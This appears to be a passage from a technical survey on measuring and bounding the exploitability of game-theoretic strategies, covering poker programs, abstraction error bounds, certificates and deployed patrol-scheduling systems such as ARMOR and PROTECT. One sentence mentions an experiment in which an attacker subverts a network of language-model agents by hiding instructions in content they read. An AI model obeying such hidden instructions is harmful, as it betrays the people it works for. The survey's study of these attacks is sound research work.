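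A program can't solve the current position in isolation, as a chess program can, because the right strategy also depends on what the attacker could have won elsewhere in the game. Brown and Sandholm explain this with a coin that only the attacker sees. The attacker can sell the coin, which gains $0.50 if it shows heads and loses $0.50 if it shows tails. Or the attacker can ask the defender to guess which side is up, winning $1 if the guess is wrong and losing $1 if it is right.

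A defender who considers only the guessing stage and assumes both sides are equally likely would find that every guess breaks even on average. But if the defender always guesses heads, the attacker can sell when the coin shows heads and ask for a guess when it shows tails, for an average gain of $0.75. Always guessing tails lets the attacker gain $0.25 on average. The defender should guess heads a quarter of the time and tails the rest of the time, which holds the attacker to an average gain of zero. The defender needs to know the selling prices to find this strategy, even though the attacker can no longer sell the coin once the guessing stage begins.

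Brown and Sandholm's safer methods include such alternatives in the problem the program solves. With each possible hand, the attacker can either play on or take an estimate of what that hand was already worth. The program must therefore find a strategy that guards against all of these hands, not just the likely ones. The table compares this approach with one that assumes the attacker has followed the original model's strategy up to that point. The exploitability figures, in mbb/g, come from a version of the shortened game in which the original model sorts hands into groups.

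| Program's strategy | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's strategy throughout | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| New solution, assuming the attacker followed the model | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| New solution, with the attacker's alternatives included (most effective version) | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

The simpler approach worked well with the two coarser models, but with the most detailed one it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. An attacker can invalidate the assumption about which cards it holds by playing differently earlier in the hand.

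The estimates for the attacker's alternatives come from the original model, which can predict the value of a game well even if it produces a poor strategy. In another of Brown and Sandholm's tests, a model with 0.02% of the full game's size predicted that the second player would win 35 mbb/g under perfect play, and the true figure was 37. The model's strategies were much worse than its prediction. An opponent could win 112 mbb/g against its strategy for the first seat and 21 mbb/g against its strategy for the second.

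Brown and Sandholm's poker program Libratus used this approach from the third betting round onward. In January 2017 it beat four top professionals by 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands. DeepStack solves the position at every decision, so it never has to translate a bet, which may help explain why local best response failed against it.

Schmid explains how DeepStack handles a bet it did not consider. DeepStack needs an upper limit on what the opponent could win with each hand, and it uses the opponent's values from just before the bet. These values work as limits because an opponent who plays optimally can't expect to win more after choosing a particular bet than before, when every option was still open.

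DeepStack still considers only a few bets when it looks ahead, which affects both its choices and its estimates. Schmid measured the effect on the estimates in 100 random positions from the last betting round, comparing the values calculated from short lists of bets with those from a list of nine. With only pot-sized and all-in bets, the total error was 25.5. Adding a half-pot bet raised it to 41.4, although the largest single error became slightly smaller. Then adding a bet of twice the pot reduced the total to 21.0. Schmid measured errors in value rather than exploitability, but here too a longer list of bets was not always better.

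### Grouped hands

Grouping hands also removes attacks from a model. If the model treats a jack and a queen as the same card, its attacker must play both the same way. A real attacker can bluff with the jack and check with the queen, which the defender's strategy was not designed to counter.

Waugh and colleagues tested this in the limit version of Leduc, where the bet sizes are fixed. In their models, players learned only whether the shared card matched their private card. When both players could also distinguish a jack, a queen and a king in their own hands, the first player's strategy was exploitable for 359.9 thousandths of a bet per hand. Merging the jack and queen for both players reduced this to 272.2, so the less detailed model again produced the better strategy.

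A model can have many equilibria, so the solver may have found a poor one. Waugh and colleagues checked this by finding the least exploitable equilibrium of each model. For the more detailed model, exploitability improved only to 357.7, which was still worse than for the simpler one. The choice of equilibrium mattered much more in another model, where the defender saw every card exactly but the attacker could not tell a queen from a king in its own hand. There, the solver's strategy was exploitable for 345.7, and the least exploitable equilibrium for 232.9.

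Even that was worse than the 219.3 for a defender who knew nothing about its own card until the shared card appeared, but whose model gave the attacker full information. Finding the best equilibrium takes as much work as solving a model with an unrestricted attacker.

In the four competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, grouping hands caused more damage than leaving out bets. But those programs' losses aren't directly comparable with the 2,403 mbb/g lost by the program that distinguished every hand, because that program played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200 and so had less to lose in each hand.

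Distinguishing more hands and including more bets both make the model larger, so removing one source of exploitability can make the other worse unless the program solves positions during play. A program that distinguishes every hand has room for only a few bets, and adding more would force it to group hands together.

### Larger models usually helped in limit hold'em

The Leduc results raised the possibility that years of work on larger models had not made poker programs any safer. Johanson and colleagues tested this once they could calculate exact exploitability in limit hold'em. They examined more than three dozen strategies and found that larger models consistently produced less exploitable strategies.

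Over four years, the University of Alberta's competition programs became less exploitable as their models grew, but the methods for grouping hands also improved during that time. Johanson and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes for each of four grouping methods. For all four, larger models gave lower exploitability, with diminishing returns. In two further tests, they split the groups of an existing model and changed nothing else. Exploitability fell slightly both times, although the same kind of change had increased it in Leduc.

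Brown and Sandholm's figures follow the same pattern. In their shortened hold'em game, increasing the number of groups from 200 to 30,000 reduced the original strategy's exploitability from 283.7 to 41.4 mbb/g. In a version that lasted one round longer, increasing the groups from 200 to 20,000 reduced it from 684.6 to 345.5.

These results are good evidence that more detailed hand groups usually help in games like hold'em, but much weaker evidence about bets the model leaves out. The rules of limit hold'em fix every bet size, so the models in Johanson and colleagues' tests could include all the attacker's bets. Brown and Sandholm's comparison also changed only the hand groups. Neither result rules out the pattern from no-limit Leduc, where adding pot-sized bets made the strategy worse.

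*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* called for a no-limit game small enough for exact calculations but still similar to full hold'em, so that researchers could measure the effects of missing bets separately. Brown and Sandholm's test with the three-quarter bet is one such measurement, but it covers only one missing bet and one gap between modelled sizes.

### Training for too long

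A strategy can also get worse in the real game while it improves in the model. Johanson and colleagues tracked two strategies, built with models of equal size that grouped hands differently, through as many as eight billion training steps. The strategies' exploitability in full limit hold'em fell quickly at first, then rose slowly and steadily while their exploitability in the models kept falling.

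Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a program keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. The four-move game shows how it can happen. Suppose training in the model with a, b and c gradually moves the defender from q = 8/9 to the model's optimum of 6/11. Each 0.01 drop in q lowers exploitability in the model by 0.03, because the defender does better against c. It also raises true exploitability by 0.06, because the defender does worse against d.

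A developer who can calculate exploitability in the full game can save copies of the strategy during training and keep the least exploitable one. If exploitability were calculated in the model instead, further training would always appear better. If the full game is too large for an exact calculation, the developer can attack the saved copies with moves from outside the model, though the results would depend on the quality of the attack.

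Johanson and colleagues also found that changing the model's payoffs could reduce exploitability. In one model, computing a strategy for a game that paid the winner 7% more than the real one reduced exploitability under the normal payoffs from 235.3 to 227.5 mbb/g. In a second model, a 4% bonus reduced it from 267.2 to 261.2. These strategies were slightly safer in the full game even though they were not equilibria in the original model. The researchers suggest that the change may hide some of the errors caused by grouping hands, but they did not establish the reason.

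### Scoring models in the full game

Exact scores in the full game also let researchers compare methods for building models. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) have a language model read a description of the game and propose features that matter strategically, such as how easily the next card could make a hand fall behind. The language model then rates every hand on each feature. An ordinary clustering program groups hands with similar ratings, and a solver finds a near-equilibrium strategy for the resulting model of the game. Li and Huang then calculate an exact best response to that strategy in the full game, where every hand is separate.

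They tested the method on two positions in no-limit hold'em with one shared card still to come. The baseline groups hands by expected strength, the chance of beating a random hand, averaged over the possible final cards. The table gives exploitability as a percentage of the pot. The language model's figures are averages over ten runs.

| Number of groups | First position: language model's features | First position: expected strength | Second position: language model's features | Second position: expected strength |
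|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.37 | 3.35 | 13.59 | 10.88 |
| 50 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 4.83 | 5.92 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 2.56 |

With both methods, more groups made the strategy less exploitable, but the better method depended on the number of groups. The language model's features did worse than expected strength with 20 groups, but with 100 they reduced exploitability by about 62%. Expected strength puts all hands on a single scale, so it can't separate hands that are equally strong on average but have very different chances of improving. With only a few groups, ranking hands by strength alone works better than using several features.

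A conventional method that also measures how much a hand's strength could change did better still. With 50 groups, its exploitability was 0.53% of the pot in the first position and 2.54% in the second. It needs a program that can evaluate poker hands, while the language model needs only a description of the rules. Li and Huang used GPT-5.5 for the main results, but two smaller models produced groups that were worse than the baseline in both positions.

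Li and Huang invented a betting game about rovers crossing unknown terrain to check that GPT-5.5 was not just repeating published poker advice. GPT-5.5's features again beat a simple ranking, by 8% with five groups and 34% with thirty. In both games, Li and Huang changed only how the game model groups private information, so their scores don't measure how much a strategy would lose to bets that the game model leaves out.

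## Guarantees that hold when the model is inaccurate

If a model game contains every move of the real game and only its payoffs are slightly wrong, a strategy that is hard to exploit in the model is also hard to exploit in the real game. Researchers have proved limits on how much the strategy's exploitability can differ between the two games in this case, and in some cases where the model merges situations or leaves part of the game unexplored.

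### The basic bound

Suppose the model and the real game have the same strategies, and the model's payoff û(x, y) is within δ of the real payoff u(x, y) for every pair of strategies. Let v̂ be the model's value, v the real game's value, and ε the exploitability of x in the model.

1. In the model, x guarantees v̂ − ε. In the real game it earns at most δ less against any attacker, so it guarantees at least v̂ − ε − δ.
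2. The best real strategy guarantees v. It earns at most δ less in the model, so it guarantees at least v − δ there. No strategy guarantees more than v̂ in the model, so v is at most v̂ + δ.
3. The real exploitability of x is therefore at most (v̂ + δ) − (v̂ − ε − δ) = ε + 2δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the real exploitability is at most 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. The payoff error counts twice because the strategy may earn up to δ less than the model predicts, and the best alternative may earn up to δ more. The strategy's guaranteed payoff is at most δ lower than in the model.

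The bound can be exact. Suppose the attacker has only one move, and the defender's payoffs in the model are 0 for A and 0.01 for B. If the real payoffs are −0.05 and 0.06, a defender who plays A has an exploitability of 0.01 in the model and 0.11 in the real game.

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove the corresponding result for any number of players in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*: if no player can gain more than ε by deviating in one game, no player can gain more than ε + 2δ in the other. They also show that comparing payoffs for pure strategies is enough, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of those.

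The first step of the proof fails if the real attacker has a move that the model lacks. There is no û for that move, so δ is undefined. In the previous section's four-move game, the model with a, b and c has the exact payoffs for those moves. A careless evaluator would set δ to zero and conclude that the exploitability is zero, when it is 2.06. A missing defender move breaks the second step instead. The guaranteed payoff still carries over, but the defender may have had a much better option.

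An evaluator can repair the proof by comparing the missing move, d, with b, which is in the model. The defender gets 2 with A and 10 with B against b, but 0 and 6 against d, so adding d lowers any strategy's guaranteed payoff by at most 4. Adding d cannot raise the value of the game, so a strategy that is optimal in the model has a true exploitability of at most 4. This calculation requires knowing that d exists and what the defender gets against it.

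### Keeping every real attack in the model

Waugh and colleagues studied models of two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall that simplify only the defender and keep every real move for the attacker. They proved that giving the defender more options or more information in such a model never makes its solution more exploitable.

Let X be the set of strategies that the model allows the defender, and Y the set of all real attacker strategies. Solving the model finds a strategy whose guaranteed payoff is

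max over x in X of [ min over y in Y of u(x, y) ]

Refining the defender's side adds strategies to X, so the maximum guaranteed payoff over X cannot fall. Exploitability is the true value v minus this payoff, and v stays the same, so exploitability cannot rise. If the model also restricted the attacker, the minimum would cover only part of Y, and the solver would no longer be maximising the guaranteed payoff.

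Their results in limit Leduc hold'em follow this rule. Against an unrestricted attacker, letting the defender tell the jack from the other two private cards reduced exploitability from 219.3 thousandths of a bet per hand to 126.3. Separating all three cards reduced it to 55.2, and removing every restriction reduced it to zero. All of the model's equilibria have the same guaranteed payoff in the real game, so it doesn't matter which one the solver finds. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for modern methods of grouping hands.

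Meeting the condition takes a lot of computation because the solver has to work out the attacker's play at every information set in the real game. In poker, both sides have about the same number of decisions, so simplifying only one side leaves at least half of an intractable problem. The approach is practical when most of the complexity is on the defender's side, or when the whole game is barely small enough to solve. The Alberta group's CFR-BR program applied this approach successfully to limit hold'em.

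The theorem ranks strategies but does not give their exploitability, which also depends on v. A second model, with an unrestricted defender and a simplified attacker, can bound v from above. Its value is at least v because the attacker has fewer options. Subtracting the first strategy's guaranteed payoff from this model's value gives an upper bound on that strategy's exploitability, although solving the second model may take just as much computation.

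### Bounds for merged situations

Most models of large games simplify both players. Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, bound the resulting error by matching each information set and action in the real game to a counterpart in the model. The player then acts in each real situation as the model's solution prescribes for its counterpart. The analyst has to measure how far the two games differ in:

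- the payoffs at matching endings
- the probabilities of matching chance events
- the probability of being in each of the situations that the model merges, which depends on how the players act

If no player can gain more than ε by deviating in the model, then in the real game a player can gain at most ε plus a sum of these differences, weighted by how likely play is to reach them. Earlier bounds did not cover such approximate equilibria, which are often all a solver can find in a large game.

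The formula accounts for the error exactly, but it contains a best response to the finished strategy in the real game, which is already enough to calculate the exploitability directly. Kroer and Sandholm get a bound without this best response by assuming that the third difference comes only from chance and then taking the worst case. The best methods for grouping poker hands don't satisfy earlier, slightly stricter versions of this assumption.

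An example in the paper shows why some such assumption is needed. A model merges two of the second player's information sets but gets every payoff exactly right, so comparing payoffs alone would show no error. In the merged set, left and right are each the better choice half the time, so the second player does equally well with either. But in the real game, the second player can tell the two sets apart and knows which choice is better in each. Choosing correctly raises their average payoff by 0.5, in a game where payoffs range from −1 to 1.

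### Continuous actions cut into steps

A radio jammer can choose any power level within a range, but most solvers need a finite list. Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, bound the error from rounding such choices. If the solver finds an exact equilibrium of the rounded game, no player can gain more in the real game than

2r + W × (c₁ + 2c₂)

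Here r is the largest payoff error caused by rounding, averaged over chance events. W is the largest payoff in the game, after adding a constant so that no payoff is negative. The terms c₁ and c₂ are sums of the errors in chance probabilities, c₁ at the levels of the tree where the player acts and c₂ at the levels where chance acts.

Suppose the jammer's power ranges from 0 to 1, and changing it by one unit changes any payoff by at most 2. With 20 equal steps, each represented by its midpoint, every power level is within 0.025 of a midpoint, so r is at most 0.05. If the power level doesn't affect any chance event, no player can gain more than 0.1 by deviating. With 200 steps, this bound falls to 0.01. Equal steps give the smallest bound when the analyst knows only how fast payoffs can change.

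Errors in chance probabilities make the bound much looser, because the formula multiplies them by W, the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. With stacks of 200 big blinds, results in no-limit hold'em range from −200 to 200, so W is 400. If a model of a game with these stakes had a total error of 0.01 in the probabilities at one chance level, that term would be 2 × 0.01 × 400 = 8 big blinds per hand, more than ten times the 0.75 a player loses by always folding.

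Bet sizes in no-limit poker don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because every choice in the range must lead to a subtree of the same shape. A player with 2.5 chips who bets 1 can still call a raise of 1, but a player who bets 2 cannot, so the two subtrees have different shapes. Kroer and Sandholm suggest adding dummy actions to make the shapes match, but they don't know how this would affect the bound. They also note that successful poker programs space their bets unevenly, for example at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the pot, plus all in.

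In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) say that bounds of this general type do not scale to no-limit hold'em and require knowing the difference between the model and the real game. Designers of large poker models still rely mainly on experiments. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) notes that it is still hard to find a method for grouping situations that works well across many games.

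### Certificates from part of the game tree

Zhang and Sandholm explore part of the real game without merging anything, and replace each unexplored branch with a lower and an upper limit on its payoffs. Suppose an attacker can choose between two branches. The tester has explored the first and found that the attacker wins at most 2 there against the defender's strategy. If the rules cap winnings in the second branch at 1, the tester can ignore it, however large it is. If the cap is 3, the tester can say only that the attacker wins at most 3, until further exploration lowers that figure.

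For a pair of strategies, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Assume that every unexplored branch pays the first player its lower limit, and find the least that the first player's strategy can earn. Call this a.
2. Assume that every unexplored branch pays the first player its upper limit, and find the most that the first player could win against the second player's strategy. Call this b.
3. The value of the game lies between a and b, so b − a is an upper bound on NashConv and on the exploitability of either strategy.

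The explored tree and the two strategies together form a certificate. Anyone can check it in time proportional to its size, without exploring the rest of the game.

The program builds a certificate by solving the partial game under each assumption. It then explores the branches that would be reached if each player were optimistic about the unknown payoffs, and repeats until the gap closes. The table shows results for games that Zhang and Sandholm solved exactly, with a final gap of zero. The last column gives the size after removing parts of the tree that proved unnecessary.

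| Game | Nodes in the full game | Share explored | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, second player sees each bid first | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, prizes in random order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Limit Leduc, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

This version of Leduc has no limit on the number of raises, so the full game is infinite. The node count in the table includes only sequences with up to 12 consecutive raises, and the program never needed to go beyond that.

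Some games have no small certificate. In one example, two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, only the second player learns the result of each round, and any certificate with a small gap must include almost the whole game tree. Zhang and Sandholm also prove that when a program can get information about a game only by exploring it, the time needed to solve the game can grow exponentially with the size of its smallest certificate. No-limit hold'em is so large that exploring even a billionth of it is infeasible.

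The method also generates its own strategies, which tend to use few actions, and this keeps the certificate small. Checking a neural network that gives every action some probability is harder. A tester can cut off branches that the network rarely enters. If the network and chance together enter a branch with probability 0.001 even when the attacker always plays toward it, the branch can change the attacker's average payoff by at most 0.001 of the payoff range. But a large game has a huge number of these branches, and their contributions add up. Zhang and Sandholm leave better ways of checking a given pair of strategies to future work.

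### Statistical bounds for simulated games

Many security models exist only as simulators, so the evaluator has to estimate each payoff by running the simulation repeatedly. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to limit the error for all the payoffs at once. If payoffs span a range c, there are K payoffs to estimate and the evaluator averages m runs for each, then with probability at least 1 − p every estimate is within

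δ = c × √[ ln(2K/p) / (2m) ]

of the true average. The result then goes into the ε + 2δ bound.

Suppose a zero-sum security game has 100 defender strategies and 100 attacker strategies, with payoffs between 0 and 1. To estimate the payoffs of all 10,000 strategy pairs to within δ = 0.05 with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 2,580 runs per pair, or 26 million in total. An exact equilibrium of the estimated game then has an exploitability of at most 0.1. Halving δ takes four times as many runs.

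For sequential games, *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) uses the same bound but estimates the parts of the game tree separately instead of reducing each pair of strategies to a single number. With high probability, this gives a smaller δ.

*Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) extends certificates to simulators that can only play games from the beginning and don't reveal the probabilities of chance events. The program estimates those probabilities from the games it has played and widens the payoff limits to allow for error. Suppose the explored tree of a two-player game has 100 chance nodes, and play has reached one with six outcomes 1,000 times in 10,000 games. The paper's formula allows an error of about 12% of the payoff range below that node. After 100,000 visits in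 a million games, the allowance falls to about 1.4%.

In versions of Goofspiel and Leduc with 54,421 and 166,366 nodes, the method produced useful guarantees after fewer games than there were nodes, though "useful" means only that the bound was smaller than the full payoff range. Zhang and Sandholm also prove that the guaranteed gap can't shrink faster than about one over the square root of the number of games, apart from a logarithmic factor. Any method of this kind therefore needs many games to produce a very small bound.

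### Ignoring errors that don't matter

The ε + 2δ bound uses the largest payoff error anywhere in the game, even for a pair of strategies that neither player would use. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) instead weights each error by how often the opponent plays the corresponding strategy in equilibrium. When one player deviates, the other keeps playing its equilibrium mixture, so errors in payoffs against strategies outside that mixture don't affect the deviating player's gain.

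This reduces the number of pairs the evaluator has to simulate. If each side has 100 strategies and uses only five of them in equilibrium, the relevant pairs number 100 × 5 + 100 × 5 − 25 = 975 instead of 10,000. The saving depends on the game. With 21 strategies per side, the relevant pairs made up 18% of the total in one test game and 82% in another, in which players allocate soldiers to battlefields.

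Over 240 test runs, the standard bound was typically 11.4 times the true figure, and Lanier and colleagues' tightest version was 2.3 times. Both calculations use the true payoffs, so they show how loose the bounds are but can't certify a new game. The researchers therefore also give a certificate that needs only simulated payoffs. To calculate what a player could gain by deviating, it assumes the maximum payoff for any unsimulated pair and adds a margin for sampling error.

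The certificate covers only the strategies in the pool. In one of the paper's experiments, an attacker tries to subvert a network of language-model agents by hiding instructions in the content they read. The attacker and defender have seven policies each. An exploitability of zero would mean that none of the seven attacker policies could do better against the defender than the equilibrium predicts, but an attacker policy outside the pool might.

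*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) accounts for uncertainty about chance events while solving the game instead of adding an error term afterwards. It finds strategies that are close to equilibrium in the worst case over all probabilities consistent with the data. If the true probabilities are among these, the same limit on how much each player can gain by changing strategy holds in the true game.

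### Combining upper and lower bounds

A trained adversary's winnings give a lower bound on the true exploitability, while a certificate gives an upper bound on what any attacker using the listed moves can win. A loose certificate may greatly overstate the danger.

Suppose a game has a value of zero, and the evaluator has calculated an upper bound of 0.11 on a strategy's exploitability. An adversary then wins 0.04 per game on average against the strategy, with a sampling error of 0.01 either way. The true exploitability is therefore between 0.03 and 0.11, with at least 90% confidence if each bound holds with 95% confidence. A better adversary could raise the lower bound, and more simulation or exploration could reduce the upper one.

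The scoring rules alone sometimes give a good enough upper bound. A Go program that alternates colours can't have an exploitability above 50 percentage points, so the lower bound of about 47 for the 2022 version of KataGo puts the true figure between about 47 and 50. For the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, the range is 6 to 50. For the version of DeepStack that played the professionals, the lower bound is still zero and nobody has a small upper bound.

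If an adversary wins clearly more than the upper bound allows, one of the assumptions behind the bound is false. For example, Lisý and Bowling's program with few bet sizes lost far more to an attacker with extra bets than its exploitability in the restricted game allowed. To detect missing moves, the adversary must play in the real game, or at least in a simulator with moves that the certificate left out. An adversary limited to the certificate's moves can reveal a calculation error but not a missing move.

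### Which assumptions can be checked

| Assumption | How an evaluator can check it |
|---|---|
| The solver came within ε of an equilibrium | Compute best responses in the model |
| Payoffs stay within the stated limits | Derive the limits from the scoring rules |
| Sampling error is at most δ | Count the independent runs and apply the formula |
| The simulator's payoffs match real ones | Compare them with real results, but only for strategies that people have actually used |
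| The list of attacker moves is complete | Consult the rules, or someone who knows what the attacker can do |

No calculation inside the model can test the last assumption, that the list of moves is complete. More simulation reduces δ only for the listed moves. In poker and Go, the list can be checked against the rules, as long as nobody cheats. In network security, the list contains the moves that the simulator's designers knew or thought of. Outside testers can prove it incomplete by succeeding with an unlisted move, which can then be added, but they can't rule out further missing moves, however many attacks fail.

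## Deployed strategies and the attackers they meet

Since 2007, police forces and the US Coast Guard have used game models to schedule patrols. A model gives the most an attacker can gain on average against a schedule, but real attackers may not fit the model. They may have a move the model leaves out, or know more or less about the schedule than it assumes. The model's payoffs may also be wrong, and some attackers don't choose their best move.

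Suppose a defender has one patrol and two targets. An attack causes a loss of 10 at A or 2 at B if the target is unguarded, and no loss if it is guarded. The defender guards A on a random 90% of days and B on the rest. An attacker who knows these odds, but not where the patrol is today, can cause an average loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 at A or 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at B. The worst-case loss is therefore 1.8 per attack. Guarding A on five days in six would make the average loss 1.67 at either target, which is the lowest achievable worst case, so the 90% schedule's exploitability is 1.8 − 1.67 = 0.13.

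| How reality differs from the model | Real average loss | The model's figure of 1.8 is |
|---|---|---|
| Missing move: the attacker can also hit an unguarded third target worth 3 | 3.0 | too low |
| Wrong payoff: an attack on B really costs 3 | 2.7 | too low |
| Wrong payoff: an attack on B really costs 1 | 1.0 | too high |
| Wrong information: the attacker can see where the patrol is today | 2.8 | too low |
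| Wrong information: the attacker knows nothing and picks at random | 1.4 | too high |
| No optimising: the attacker picks the better target only 60% of the time | 1.48 | too high |

Leaving an attacker move out of the model can make the estimated worst-case loss too low, but not too high. Errors in the payoffs or in what attackers are assumed to know can make it either. Attackers who choose badly make the estimate too high, at least in a zero-sum game. If the two sides value the targets differently, an attacker's mistake may hurt the defender more than the attacker's best move would.

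With the third target in the example, even the best schedule loses 2.31 per attack, so the 90% schedule's exploitability is 0.69.

### Airport checkpoints in Los Angeles

Los Angeles International Airport has too few officers to watch every road and terminal. In August 2007, its police began using ARMOR, a program that randomises where they set up vehicle checkpoints. That November, they began using it for dog patrols too. Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the underlying game in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (2009). The police commit to a probability for each arrangement of checkpoints, and the attacker then picks one road or stays away. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the day's arrangement. The model includes several types of attacker, such as terrorists and smugglers, because the police don't know whom they will face. In the largest game for the dog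 patrols, the police had 784 possible arrangements and each attacker could choose among eight terminals.

ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The game isn't zero-sum, since even a captured attacker may value the publicity. ARMOR therefore looks for the schedule that gives the police the best average result when each attacker acts in their own interest, which may differ from the schedule with the smallest worst-case loss. Pita and colleagues guarantee that ARMOR makes the best use of the available officers, "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled".

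In such a game, the defender can benefit from being watched. Pita and colleagues give an example where the defender gets 2 if both sides choose at the same time, but 3.5 by committing to an even mixture of two actions, because the attacker then prefers a different reply. An attacker who hasn't observed the mixture may not make that reply, so the defender could lose the benefit. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate concerns about whether the Stackelberg model is always appropriate.

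The model also leaves out attackers who strike two places at once or who spot today's checkpoint and take another road. The police now move checkpoints during the day, which makes a single sighting less useful to an attacker.

Most of the numerical evidence for ARMOR comes from its own model. For one Friday, the model gave the police a payoff of 1.37 with three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule and −1.47 with six teams choosing terminals uniformly at random. This comparison uses the same payoffs and attacker behaviour that ARMOR optimises for, so it can't reveal a mistake in either.

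Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, report that when the designers quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same and the schedule for two changed slightly. But Taylor and colleagues warn that other changes to the payoffs could change the schedule arbitrarily.

In January 2009, officers at the airport found firearms in seven stops and made five arrests. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that gun and drug seizures rose significantly after the police adopted ARMOR, and that they kept using it for ten years. A larger budget also let the police run several checkpoints at once instead of one, so ARMOR may not have caused the rise, and nobody knows how many weapons got through.

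The improvement over the old schedule is clear even without data on attacks. Before ARMOR, each checkpoint stayed in place all day and the police rotated through the sites in a fixed order, so an observer could predict the next site.

### Why real attacks can't test the worst case

Suppose an airport has no terrorist attacks in ten years. If attacks happen independently at a constant rate, this record rules out only rates above about 0.3 a year (one attack every 3.3 years) with 95% confidence. It also can't show whether the schedule deterred anyone, since there may have been nobody to deter. Taylor and colleagues note that switching the protection on and off to compare results would be impractical at best and unethical at worst, and that much of the relevant data is secret. Mock attacks are more realistic than calculations, but they are expensive, hard to repeat and can be dangerous if the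 guards don't know about them.

Patrol schedules are easier to test when the offences are common. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes a large field trial of TRUSTS, a program for scheduling patrols on the Los Angeles transit system. The TRUSTS schedules did significantly better than the competing ones, even though real-time knowledge had improved the competing schedules. In April 2014, rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park tested PAWS, a similar program for protecting wildlife. Poachers return often enough for rangers to gather evidence about their behaviour, though mostly in the areas the rangers patrol. Such trials measure performance against typical offenders, and an unusually well-prepared offender might do much better against the same schedule.

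### Defences built for imperfect attackers

In laboratory experiments that Taylor and colleagues summarise, people played the attacker in a game about pirates guarding treasure. The participants knew the payoffs and earned money based on their performance. Some knew the guards' strategy exactly, while others had partial information or none. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniformly random ones in every condition. Newer schedules designed to exploit the participants' mistakes did even better against some participants. But the participants weren't real attackers, who may be more skilled and have longer to prepare.

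The Coast Guard's program for Boston, PROTECT, assumes that attackers make mistakes of this kind. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) models their choices with quantal response, in which the probability of attacking a target is proportional to e^(λU), where U is the attacker's average payoff there. An attacker with λ = 0 chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choice approaches a best response.

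With the Boston payoffs, attackers choose targets almost at random at λ = 0.5 and nearly always choose the best target at λ = 4. An and colleagues computed schedules for different values of λ and chose λ = 1.5, which gave the best average result against attackers spread evenly over this range. In simulations, this schedule did better throughout the range than the worst-case schedule, which assumes a perfect attacker. They based the range on the judgement of Coast Guard experts and the behaviour of the model, because there were no attacks from which to estimate λ.

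The two-target example shows the trade-off. The table gives the average loss per attack when the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss.

| Attacker | Guard A on 90% of days | Worst-case schedule: guard A on five days in six |
|---|---|---|
| Random (λ = 0) | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
| λ = 1.5 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| λ = 4 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
| Best response | 1.80 | 1.67 |

A defender might still choose the worst-case schedule to guard against a better attacker. With that schedule, the defender loses 0.19 more per attack when λ = 0.5 but 0.13 less against a best response. If every attacker is one of these two kinds, the worst-case schedule does better on average only if more than 58% of them are optimal. But a defender who rarely sees an attack can't estimate that share, and the most careful planners may also intend the most harm. Attackers can also improve quickly, as when a Go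 expert learned to beat KataGo by studying a trained adversary's games.

A worst-case schedule protects the defender only if it is carried out accurately. An and colleagues simulated patrol errors by changing each target's chance of protection by up to 0.1 or 0.2, then let the attacker respond to the altered schedule. With these errors, the schedule designed for imperfect attackers did better than the worst-case schedule at every λ they tested, from 0 to 6. A worst-case schedule tends to leave several targets equally attractive, so an error that lowers protection at any of them gives the attacker a better option, while the schedule for imperfect attackers typically has only one weakest target.

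In the two-target example, suppose each target's probability of protection is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. An optimal attacker who knows the altered probabilities causes an average loss of 2.17 against the worst-case schedule and 1.90 against the 90% schedule. A defender who wants protection against such an attacker should therefore include patrol errors in the model before computing the worst case.

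PROTECT began scheduling Boston's patrols in April 2011. Before then, the Coast Guard had patrolled much less on one day of the week than on the others, and it didn't consistently visit the most valuable targets more often than others. Both problems disappeared afterwards. A team of mock attackers judged the patrols a stronger deterrent than before, and crews reported more illicit activity. The crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so PROTECT may not explain all of the improvement. As in Los Angeles, these results don't show how the patrols would do against a serious attacker.

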